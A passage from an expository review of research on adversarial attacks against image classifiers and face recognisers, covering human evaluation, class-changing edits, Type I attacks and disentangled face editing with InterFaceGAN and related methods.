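A significance test can't show that two groups of images look equally real, because a failure to find a difference may only mean there were too few raters. Fazlija and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap larger than their tolerance of 0.2 points. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, so no attack passed. People who rated AdvPP's images also trusted the real photographs less, which suggests that subtle edits made them suspicious of all the images.

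Participants in the study rated modification and did not name the object, so their ratings can't show whether the true label survived. Counting an image as having "fooled the model" assumes that it did. That assumption is usually reasonable for colour changes but much less safe for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of ACA's 42.8% may be images that now show a different object, and asking participants for the class, as the MNIST workers were asked, would have found them.

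They also tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could replace the participants at an early stage. It rated the 2,966 original photographs and all 6,924 successful adversarial images on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images costs about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a full study with people. GPT-4o rated 96% of the originals positively. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It can therefore reject an attack whose changes are obvious, but its positive ratings are weak evidence that images look real to people, since it rated most of AdvPP's images as real and people did not.

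GPT-4o answered the same question as the participants, so its ratings don't measure class either. Asking it to name the object would be just as easy, but it would then be another classifier, and its answers would need checking against human labels on generated images. In the MNIST experiment, the ordinary classifier rejected up to a quarter of the valid generated images.

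## Edits that change what the object is

An edit can change a picture's true label. If the classifier's output stays the same after such an edit, the error is called excessive invariance.

### Small changes that make a different digit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made edits of this kind on purpose, continuing the same five researchers' 2019 experiments on handwritten digits. Their definition also requires the change to stay within a limit ε. Without this limit the attack would be trivial, because an attacker given a picture of an 8 could submit any unedited digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 as the edited version.

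An algorithm made most of the images. Given a picture of a digit, such as an 8, it searches the training pictures of all other digits for the closest one. Before comparing, it rotates each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide, and shears and resizes it, on the assumption that none of this alters which digit people read. If the closest match is a 3, changing the pixels where the two pictures differ strongly is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, but some of those changes are unnecessary. The algorithm therefore groups the pixels into regions, tries every combination of regions, and uses a conditional generator to estimate how plausible each result is as a picture of a digit. This pruning halved the size of the change on average.

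Another version of the attack limits the change to each pixel separately. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel may change by more than ε, which was 0.3 or 0.4. The algorithm picks a target digit that is easy to reach (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and shifts every pixel's brightness towards the target's as far as the limit allows.

One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, in whatever way seemed to change which digit the image showed. The image editor enforced the limit.

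Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. The labellers were careful. All of them gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unedited digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digit changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels (about 26 of 784 on average) | Algorithm | 55% |
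| 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn nearly nine in ten digits into something else, while the algorithm succeeded on fewer than four in ten. A low success rate for an automatic attack is therefore weak evidence that a limit is safe.

### How certified classifiers scored

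Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a classifier by Zhang and colleagues. For 87% of the test digits, this classifier was proven to keep the correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the algorithm had made at that limit, it output the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's labels on 12%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

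The proof correctly shows that the classifier's answer stays fixed within the limit. Calling the result "87% robust accuracy" also assumes that the correct answer stays fixed, and at 0.4 it often does not.

Classifiers without a proof showed the same pattern. One defended model, Binary-ABS, kept the original label on 60% of digits under ordinary attacks at 0.4, which counts as strong robustness. On the algorithm's images that people now read as a different digit, its output matched the new human label only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. At 0.3, the undefended network matched the new label 33% of the time, and the two models built to withstand changes of that kind matched it 0% of the time. For this comparison, Tramèr and colleagues used the most common human label and dropped the 70% rule, so the images probably include some on which people disagreed.

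### Why too large a radius forces the error

For any image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class. Suppose that ε*(x) is 0.35 for a certain 3, and that the changed image shows a 5. A classifier that labels the 3 correctly and gives the same answer for everything within 0.4 of it must also call that 5 a 3. More data or a better network cannot help, because any classifier that meets this requirement makes the same error.

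Lowering the radius to 0.3 removes this error but allows the opposite one. Pixel distance does not match human judgement of similarity, so some pictures more than 0.35 away from the 3 will still plainly show a 3, perhaps with a thicker stroke. The guarantee does not cover these pictures, so the classifier may get them wrong, and no single radius excludes both errors for the original 3.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that puts every picture closer to pictures of the same digit than to any picture of another digit is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure, somebody could store one example of each digit, give every new picture the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. A researcher therefore can't certify that an attribute edit preserved the label by finding the right distance and setting a limit on it.

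The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives a simple example of how a classifier can be robust to small changes and also miss differences that people can see. The classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before it processes the image. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the halfway point, so the classifier is very robust to them. But on a black background, a stroke slightly darker than halfway is visible to people and disappears when rounded to black. An image of a 4 and an image of a 1 can therefore become identical, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

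These errors hardly show up in ordinary test scores. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the test set may contain no images like the edited ones. MNIST also has shortcuts that survive large changes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels predicts the class 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although that number is not what makes a digit an 8.

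Photographs have the same problem when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same size, measured by Euclidean distance between images, was imperceptible. A classifier whose label stays the same under every change of that size would give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. In 2020 this was mostly a warning, because nobody could yet train a photograph classifier that was very robust to such changes.

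### Training on the edited images

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a digit classifier can learn to recognise the new class. They made 500 images with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues and trained on them with two sets of labels. One set came from the algorithm, which they describe as keeping the label of the starting digit. The other used the most common answer from ten people who labelled each image. They tested on the hand-made digits.

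| Training | Unedited digits | Ordinary attacks (0.3 per pixel) | Hand-made digits with a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited digits only | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Also on ordinary attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Then on class-changing images, algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Then on class-changing images, human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary attacks and class-changing images together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

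Training against ordinary attacks lowered the classifier's score on the hand-made digits by 22 points, which agrees with the earlier findings. Adding class-changing images afterwards with the algorithm's labels made the classifier much worse on both kinds of attack. With human labels, the classifier recovered part of the loss on the hand-made digits but lost over a third of its score on ordinary attacks.

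The network that had seen only unedited digits fell to 7.9% accuracy on them after training with the algorithm's labels. This is worse than guessing, and a mixture of right and wrong labels is unlikely to be the only cause.

Training on both kinds at once gave the best compromise but did not beat either specialist classifier at its own task. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of the attack images a classifier receives have changed class. The scores also varied a lot during training, and a test set of 100 images is too small to distinguish differences of a few points. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy, adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks. Classifiers trained this way matched the human labels more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

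### Type I attacks

In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed the limit on the size of the change and tried to make the change as obvious as possible. A Type I attack exploits a classifier's excessive invariance, for example by turning a 3 into an 8 while the classifier still outputs "3". If "3" is the positive class, that output is a false positive, or Type I error in statistics, which gives the attack its name. An ordinary attack on a 3 produces a false negative, or Type II error.

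Tang and colleagues explain the difference between ordinary and Type I attacks with an example that has three features. People sort some objects by features 1 and 2, while a classifier has learned to sort them by features 1 and 3 and makes no mistakes on its training examples. Changing feature 3 changes the classifier's answer but not how people sort the object, so feature 3 is "unnecessary". Changing feature 2 turns the object into something else for people but leaves the classifier's answer the same, so feature 2 is "missing". Ordinary attacks change unnecessary features, while Type I attacks change missing ones.

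Adding noise to pixels will seldom turn one face into another, so the attack needs a generative model. Tang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds an image from the code. They also trained a classifier f₂ that reads the class from the code. The attack begins at the code z of the source image and adjusts it to minimise, apart from two small terms that keep the code in a region where the decoder works well,

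−log f₂(y′ | z) + k·J₁

Here y′ is the new class, J₁ measures how far the attacked model's output has moved from its original output, and k is a weight. For a face recogniser, J₁ is the distance between the embeddings of the old and new images. The weight k starts at zero, so the image can change class. It then rises and pulls the model's output back to where it was.

In one run this turned a 4 into a 5 that the attacked classifier still labelled 4 with 99.41% confidence. For faces, Tang and colleagues started from 1,000 photographs and tried to change the person's gender while the recogniser FaceNet still matched the old and new pictures, which it does when the distance it computes between them is below 1.242. An attack succeeded if FaceNet output "match" and the result was a face of the other gender, and so of a different person. Thirty annotators judged whether the result was a face and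 which gender it showed. The average success rate was 69.8%.

Using gender as the test of identity is practical because annotators can judge the gender of people they don't know. But it assumes that changing a face's apparent gender always produces a different person, and raters asked directly about identity might disagree.

A second version of the attack uses distance between latent codes, rather than human judgement, to decide that the person has changed. It searches StyleGAN's latent codes for one that is at least a fixed distance from the original but produces a face that FaceNet still matches to the original face. *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, gives a reason to distrust this measure. They moved StyleGAN's intermediate code, which controls the picture's style more directly, a long way from its starting point while keeping the generated face almost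 the same. The average FaceNet distance between the old and new faces was 0.332. A small change in a latent code can also produce a new face.

Defences against ordinary attacks did little against Type I examples. Feature squeezing, for example, runs the classifier on the image and on a smoothed copy with fewer shades, and rejects the image if the two outputs differ too much. At a setting that rejected 5% of unedited digits, it rejected between 73% and 90% of ordinary adversarial examples but only 7.6% of the Type I ones, which contain no noise for the smoothing to remove.

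After retraining on ordinary attacks, FaceNet was correct on only 11% to 14% of the Type I face pairs, compared with 55% after retraining on other Type I pairs. Tang and colleagues conclude that the two errors have separate causes. However, the recogniser retrained on Type I pairs also scored above 98% on ordinary attacks, which fits that conclusion less well. Their table has no row for FaceNet before retraining, so this score may just reflect how easy those attacks were.

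### Edits to objects in photographs

The digit and face attacks were meant to change the class. Most people who edit photographs to test a classifier want the class to stay the same, so they need a way to make sure it does.

One way to avoid changing what the object is is never to repaint it. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) edits 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes, using existing pixel-level outlines of the animals. To change an animal's size or position, the method cuts it out, fills the hole with generated background, and pastes the animal back in smaller or somewhere else. A diffusion model then blends the animal with the background. At each denoising step, the method restores the animal's original pixels inside the outline, so the model alters only what lies outside it. Background edits work the same way, with an extra term that steers the model towards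 simpler or busier textures. Each photograph was edited in eleven ways, giving 47,872 images.

A diffusion model can degrade a photograph even without editing it, so Li and colleagues ran a control in which the model only added noise and then removed it. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for an older and a newer classifier.

| Edit | ResNet-50 (92.7% on the originals) | ConvNeXt-B (96.4% on the originals) |
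|---|---|---|
| Control, no edit | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Background optimised to fool a classifier | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Animal as large as fits | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 12.4 |
| Rotated | 25.1 | 13.0 |

The control accounts for little of the loss from most edits. Making the animal as large as possible is a rough second control, because it involves the same cutting and pasting, and it also causes little loss. The figure for position includes the effect of shrinking. Li and colleagues moved only animals that they had already shrunk to 5%, because a large animal leaves no room to move it. Moving the animal added about 5 points to the loss for ResNet-50 and 3 for ConvNeXt-B, and the shrinking caused the rest.

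The outline is good evidence that the animal is still there, but the background can introduce another correct label. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a night snake "spider web" after the background was made busier. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's attention shifting to the background. But ImageNet has a spider web class, so if the model generated something that people would call a web, both labels are correct. The risk is greatest for backgrounds optimised to fool a classifier, because adding a recognisable object of another class is an effective way to do that. People would have to look at those pictures to tell how much of the 29.9 points is classifier error.

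Li and colleagues dealt with failed edits by using only animals, which tend to appear against uncluttered natural backgrounds, and dropping classes such as stoves and mortarboards. They also found that their diffusion model draws people badly, which leaves the object intact but makes the image look strange. Their automatic checks measure realism by comparing the edited images with ordinary ImageNet photographs. The claim that people can still recognise an animal when it fills 5% of the picture is the researchers' own.

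*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) allows many more kinds of edit and protects the class through the wording of a caption. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model rewrites one part of the description: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium, as when a photograph becomes a painting. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while preserving as much of the original as possible. The edited image keeps the original label.

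One filter, a language model that measures similarity of meaning, discards captions whose edit comes too close to the labelled category, because such an edit may have replaced the labelled object. One of the paper's own sample edits does this, turning "hockey puck" into "basketball". After the image is generated, CLIP, a model that places pictures and sentences in a common space, checks that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption and that it fits the new caption better than the old one.

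These filters only keep the label in the caption. Unlike the software behind ImageNet-E, Stable Diffusion redraws the whole picture, including the labelled object, so the object on the table may no longer look like a hockey puck even if the caption still contains those words. CLIP tests whether the requested change happened, but not whether unrequested changes did. Like a second face recogniser, it can also be wrong.

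### Which properties define a category

Whether an edit preserves the true label depends on the property being edited as well as on the tool. Here, a property is incidental to a class if informed observers would keep the label when only that property changes, and defining if they would not.

If a generator repaints a red car blue in a photograph, the true label is still "car", because colour doesn't distinguish cars from lorries or bicycles. The same is true of any other colour the generator can produce. If the classifier now outputs "lorry", it is wrong. The evaluator only needs to check that the generator changed the paint and left the body alone.

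If an edit gives a zebra a plain brown coat, most observers will call it a horse, although someone who knows the animals may hesitate at the short upright mane and stocky build. If the edit also makes the mane fall to one side and lengthens the legs, that person will no longer hesitate. The true label has now changed, unlike the car's, so a classifier that outputs "horse" is correct, and one that still outputs "zebra" makes the error that Type I attacks are designed to find.

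Several properties together define a zebra, and observers weigh them differently. The label therefore tends to change gradually over several edits, with no single edit that clearly turns the zebra into something else. Attribute entanglement speeds this up. In photographs, brown animals of that general shape are nearly always horses, so an edit meant only to make the coat brown may also give the animal a horse's mane and legs.

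Whether a property is incidental or defining depends on the list of classes. Colour is incidental to "car" but matters a great deal for "taxi" in a city where taxis are yellow. In a LANCE example, a photograph labelled "dog sled", Prabhu and colleagues found ResNet-50 highly sensitive to the breed of the dogs pulling the sled. Breed doesn't determine whether something is a dog sled, so this sensitivity is a fault. If the same photograph were labelled "Siberian husky", which is also an ImageNet class, changing the breed would make that label wrong.

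Edits that change the medium are a harder case. LANCE can turn a hockey puck in an image into a painting or a 3D model of one. Many people would still say the picture shows a hockey puck, but would say no if asked whether a real puck is present. Before counting errors, the researcher has to decide whether the label includes depictions of an object or only the object itself.

### Why fine-grained classes leave little room

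Dog breeds, bird species and car models differ in the small properties that attribute edits change. ImageNet treats toy, miniature and standard poodles as separate classes, though they differ mainly in size. Shrinking a car in a photograph makes it seem further away, but shrinking a poodle beside an unchanged sofa changes the best evidence of its class, even if every pixel of the dog comes from the original.

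The edit strengths that produce a valid attack can be pictured as an interval. Suppose an edit has a strength α that starts at 0, the classifier's label changes at α = 2, and most observers' labels change at α = 9. Any strength between 2 and 9 yields an adversarial example, so overshooting a little does no harm. Between two similar breeds, observers may change their label at 3. If the classifier distinguishes these breeds well, its label may also change close to 3, which leaves almost no interval. An attack that keeps increasing α until the classifier's label changes will then often stop at a picture of the other breed, and this will be counted as a success even though the classifier is right. With fine-grained classes, a high success rate may therefore reflect class drift, and it should be treated with more suspicion when the classifier is more accurate.

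Coarse scoring can widen the interval again. If a researcher counts only confusions between dogs and other animals as errors, edits that turn one breed into another don't affect the error count. But the test can then no longer detect mistakes between breeds, which may be the mistakes the researcher was looking for.

### Images on the border between classes

An attack that follows a classifier's decision boundary, or moves an image gradually from one class towards another, will produce some images that people label differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, in which changes of 32/255 per pixel were enough to interpolate between classes. Some published defences aim to ignore changes of that size. They also cite a pattern of 16/255 per pixel that makes a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. A person could reasonably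 label the result "cat", "shower curtain" (an ImageNet class) or "a shower curtain with a cat on it".

Such an image has no single true label, so the usual definitions do not apply to it. SCOOTER would still assign it one by taking the annotators' most common answer. If annotators split 52 to 48 between "cat" and "shower curtain", another group could reverse the label and change whether the classifier is judged correct.

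In the digit study, Tramèr and colleagues report that, under the 70% rule, 55 of the 100 images with few altered pixels had a new digit, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreed digit. Those counts add up to 107, so at least one is wrong, but images without an agreed digit were clearly a noticeable share. Rauter and colleagues labelled each image with the most common answer from ten people and required no minimum level of agreement, so any image in their set without an agreed label entered training with a firm one.

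A threshold such as 70% is the simplest remedy, provided the study reports how many images it removed. However, the images nearest the border are often the ones an attack was designed to find, so a high threshold can discard most of the attack's output. The alternative is to keep the images and compare the classifier's probabilities with the share of people who chose each class. A classifier that gives "cat" 55% and "shower curtain" 45% on the picture above is about as uncertain as the annotators, and it has made no error. One that gives "shower curtain" 99% is overconfident, which is a different fault from misclassifying a picture whose class is clear.

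## Separating age, gender and eyeglasses in a face generator

An edit that changed only a person's age would be much less likely to make the face look like somebody else's. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced InterFaceGAN to make such edits with existing generators, without retraining them. Shen and colleagues extended the work in 2020. At least one attack on face recognisers builds on InterFaceGAN's latent directions.

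### Training a boundary for each attribute

Most of the 2019 experiments use PGGAN, a face generator whose latent code consists of 512 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Shen and colleagues studied five attributes and treated each as binary: facing left or right, not smiling or smiling, young or old, female or male, and without or with eyeglasses. They scored the generated faces on these attributes with a network trained on labelled celebrity photographs.

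They fit the boundary between the highest- and lowest-scoring faces with a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. They trained it on 14,000 of the 20,000 latent codes and kept 6,000 for testing. They left out the faces in between because the scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people.

On the 6,000 test codes, each boundary agreed with the scoring network at least 95.6% of the time. On the 480,000 other faces, agreement fell to 90.3% for pose, 84.2% for gender, 80.1% for glasses, 78.5% for smiling and 75.3% for age. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the scoring network's own errors on ambiguous faces, and some may arise because the real dividing surface is curved.

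### How closely the attributes are linked

Shen and colleagues compared three numbers for each pair of attributes:

- the correlation between the two attribute scores in the real photographs that the generator learned from
- the same correlation in the 500,000 generated faces
- the cosine between the two latent directions, n₁ · n₂.

The last two should be equal if the generator behaves as the method assumes. Suppose the score of attribute i is λᵢ(nᵢ · z), where λᵢ sets how fast the score rises along the direction nᵢ. The entries of z are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance of two scores is λ₁λ₂(n₁ · n₂) and their standard deviations are λ₁ and λ₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, n₁ · n₂.

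The values for PGGAN are close to this. A positive number means that two of the traits (facing right, smiling, being old, being male and wearing glasses) tend to occur together.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
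| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Pose and gender | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Smile and glasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Pose and glasses | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Age, gender and glasses are linked to one another, while pose and smiling are nearly independent of everything else. The 2020 paper reports very similar correlations in the real photographs and the generated faces. In each linked pair, the correlation is a little lower than the cosine, as expected if the scores contain some noise.

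Shen and colleagues also edited 2,000 generated faces and scored them again. In PGGAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making a face older hardly changed the glasses score. The cosine between the two directions cannot reflect this difference because it is the same whichever attribute comes first. Age changes gradually, while glasses either appear or do not, so the small push towards glasses from an age edit may not be enough to make them appear.

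### Why age, gender and glasses move together

The link between age, gender and glasses comes largely from PGGAN's training photographs, a celebrity collection called CelebA-HQ, in which old men wear glasses more often than young women do. If the generator gave glasses to both groups equally often, the discriminator could use that difference to tell generated pictures from photographs. Training therefore pushes the generator towards the mix found in the photographs.

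The numbers in a PGGAN code are independent of each other, so under the linear assumption two attributes can be correlated only if their directions are not perpendicular. There is no reason why celebrities who face right should be older than those who face left, and the cosine between the pose and age directions is indeed close to zero.

Shen and colleagues' method for finding the directions picks up the same mix of age, gender and glasses. The 10,000 generated faces with the highest age scores probably include many men with glasses, while the 10,000 with the lowest scores probably include few. A boundary that separates these groups will separate them partly by gender and glasses.

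The scoring network also learned from celebrity photographs, so it may score faces with glasses as older. Some of the measured link between glasses and age would then come from the scoring network, and the generator would be less entangled than it appears.

### Removing one attribute from another's direction

InterFaceGAN corrects a direction by subtracting the part of it that points along another. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, the code moves along

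n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

This is the projection of n₁ onto the boundary of attribute 2. Moving the code along it keeps the distance to that boundary the same, so the score of attribute 2 should not change.

An invented example shows a drawback of the correction. Suppose a latent code has only two numbers, the age direction is a = (0.8, 0.6), and the gender direction is g = (1, 0). Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8, much higher than the 0.49 measured in PGGAN.

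1. **Before the correction.** A step of 3 units along a moves the code from (0, 0) to (2.4, 1.8). The code has moved 3 units in age and 2.4 units towards "male", so gender changes by 80% as much as age.
2. **The correction.** Subtracting the gender part gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). This vector has length 0.6, and dividing by that length gives the corrected unit direction (0, 1).
3. **After the correction.** A step of 3 units along (0, 1) leaves gender unchanged but moves the code only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units in age. Getting the full 3 units of age takes a step of 3 / 0.6 = 5 units, about 1.7 times as long.

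For directions with cosine c, the corrected step has to be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long. In PGGAN, where the cosine between age and gender is 0.49, that is about 1.15 times. The correction therefore lengthens the step only slightly in PGGAN, but it lengthens it much more for closely linked attributes. In the invented example, the step ends 5 units from the starting point, about as far from a boundary as randomly drawn codes ever lie.

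Removing gender from the age direction does not remove age from the gender direction, so an edit to gender needs its own correction. To protect several attributes at once, the method subtracts the edit direction's projection onto the space that their directions span. Subtracting gender and then glasses would not be enough, because those two directions are not perpendicular and subtracting glasses would bring back a little gender.

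Shen and colleagues demonstrate the correction on example faces. Without it, ageing a woman's face tended to make it look male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The correction left the protected attributes barely changed. In one corrected example the hair blended into the background, which they attribute to hair being linked to gender. They suggest that adding a direction for the background might fix this.

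### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

StyleGAN has two latent spaces, Z and W. A small network maps a random code z, sampled from a normal distribution as in PGGAN, to a code w in W, and the generator produces the face from w. Training does not force the codes in W to follow any particular distribution, so W can adapt to the attributes in the photographs.

Large edits changed other attributes less in W than in Z. When Shen and colleagues made a face much older, hair length and face shape changed in Z but not in W. When they turned the head a long way, skin colour changed in Z and was more stable in W. Small edits gave similar results in both spaces. The directions for the five attributes were also almost all perpendicular in W.

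An age edit in W still added glasses. On average, such edits raised the age score by 0.54, the gender score by only 0.03 and the glasses score by 0.20. In the 2019 paper, Shen and colleagues explain that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already includes glasses but is perpendicular to the glasses direction, so the projection subtracts almost nothing and the glasses stay. In Z, where the two directions are not perpendicular, the projection did remove the glasses.

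A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two attributes are separate. Cosine equals correlation when the numbers in the code are independent, which holds in Z but not necessarily in W. Shen and colleagues suspect that flat boundaries do not fit W very accurately, and suggest a non-linear classifier instead.

### Why perpendicular directions do not secure identity

Projection protects only the attributes that have a trained classifier. An age direction corrected for pose, smiling, gender and glasses is perpendicular to only four directions in a 512-dimensional space, so the edit may still change the width of the jaw, the distance between the eyes or any other unlabelled feature. Projection also assumes that the boundaries are flat, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that long edits may fail for that reason.

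Identity cannot simply be added to the list of protected attributes, because it has as many values as there are people, whereas "old" and "wearing glasses" each divide faces into two groups. Training a boundary between one person and everyone else would require many pictures of that person, and a randomly generated face comes with only one. Even with such a boundary, protecting identity would remove some of the age edit's own effects, because people recognise each other partly by features that change with age.

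Shen and colleagues used a face recognition model to measure how much each edit changed a face's identity. The table gives the distance between the model's embeddings of the face before and after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means the faces are less alike.

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
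| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The directions in W are nearly perpendicular, yet an age edit there still moved the embedding by 0.28, more than a smile did. These distances also depend on how hard a face is to recognise, so turning the head or putting on glasses produced large distances without changing who the person is. The averages come without a match threshold, so we cannot tell from them how many of the faces a recogniser would have rejected.

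StyleGAN offers a partial remedy because it feeds the code into 18 layers, and an edit can be limited to some of them. Restricting the age edit to two middle layers (numbers 4 and 5, counting from 0) reduced the identity distance from 0.28 to 0.09, but it also reduced the rise in the age score from 0.54 to 0.23. The layers that control glasses come earlier, so this restriction probably avoids most of the unwanted glasses too. The same approach doesn't help with gender, because layers 2 and 3 produced nearly all of the change in the gender score (0.44 of 0.45) and nearly all of the identity distance (0.37 of 0.40).

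### A separate direction for each face

InterFaceGAN uses one age direction for every face. Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, found that glasses could still appear with age after the projection, and argued that a single direction cannot capture how attributes are linked in every face. Their method also computes a direction for each face, by running the face through an attribute classifier and calculating which small change to the latent code would change the classifier's score fastest. The edit direction is a weighted average of this direction and the general one. The method takes a small step, recomputes the direction at the new code, and repeats.

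To compare the methods, they measured the share of faces whose target attribute changed and the share that kept the protected attribute at each edit strength. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it would be 1 for a perfect method. With general directions alone, the average area was 0.866. The best mixture, which kept 75% weight on the general direction for the target attribute and used only the face's own direction for the protected one, reached 0.903, closing roughly a quarter of the gap to 1.

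Because the method follows one classifier's scores, it could in principle find codes that fool the classifier without changing the face as intended. Han and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring the results with a different set of classifiers. They also asked 100 people to pick the edited faces that looked natural, showed the intended change in the target attribute and left the protected attribute unchanged. People accepted 69.7% of the new method's results and 62.1% of InterFaceGAN's. The criteria did not include whether the picture still showed the same person.

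### Stronger edits and lost matches

Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023), in *GANalyzer*, replaced the boundary with an average. They generated about 100,000 faces with StyleGAN-type generators, sorted the codes by attribute, and computed the mean code m of each group, such as all the faces classified as old. The edited code is αm plus a reconstruction of z − m, the difference between the face's own code and the mean. If the reconstruction is exact, the result is

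z + (α − 1)m

which is again a step along a fixed line. To suppress an unwanted attribute, the method subtracts a multiple of that attribute's mean code. The researcher chooses the multiple by hand, whereas projection calculates how much to remove.

Tests on 10,000 generated faces measured how strongly each edit worked and how often a face model still matched the edited face with the original.

| Edit | Strength α | Effect of the edit | Still matched the original |
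|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3.5 | 8.5 years older on average | 96.3% |
| Older | 4.0 | 9.7 years older on average | 90.5% |
| Older | 5.0 | 12.1 years older on average | 63.8% |
| To male | 2.5 | 94.4% classified as male | 79.7% |
| To male | 3.0 | 99.4% classified as male | 53.1% |
| To male | 4.0 | 99.6% classified as male | 41.9% |
| To female | 2.5 | 66.5% classified as female | 99.7% |
| To female | 4.0 | 97.1% classified as female | 92.8% |

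As edits get stronger, identity matches fall much faster than the intended effect grows. The last 2.4 years of ageing lowered the match rate by 27 points. Raising the strength of the male edit from 2.5 to 4.0 changed the classification of only another 5% of faces, but nearly halved the share that still matched. An experimenter who raises the strength until every edit succeeds will therefore lose many identities for few additional successes.

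The female edit preserved far more matches than the male one. Fard and colleagues found that "female" had almost no entanglement with other attributes, while "male" was linked with anger and age, which may explain part of the difference. Subtracting half of the mean code for anger removed almost all the link between "male" and anger, but the male edit still made people look older.

### Training on several pictures of one person

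A generator that learns from single photographs has no information about which changes leave a person recognisable. Suwała, Wójcik and colleagues (2023), in *Face Identity-Aware Disentanglement in StyleGAN*, tried to supply it with 12,194 frames from 573 online videos, many of them celebrity interviews, which show the same person in different poses and with different expressions. Their method, PluGeN4Faces, leaves StyleGAN unchanged and adds a network that converts its codes into another form and back. In the new form, each labelled attribute has its own coordinate, and the remaining numbers describe everything else, including identity. During training, a penalty pulls these remaining numbers together for frames of the same person:

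Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the remaining numbers for two frames. An edit changes one attribute's coordinate and keeps s fixed.

To compare methods fairly, they made each edit only as strong as an independent classifier needed to recognise the new attribute. They then measured the mean squared difference between ArcFace embeddings of the original and edited faces, where lower is better. How well this measures identity depends on how well ArcFace copes with such edits. PluGeN and StyleFlow are earlier methods without the penalty.

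| Edit | PluGeN4Faces | PluGeN | StyleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a smile | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| To male | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| To female | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Younger | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Add glasses | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Older | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 16 edits | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

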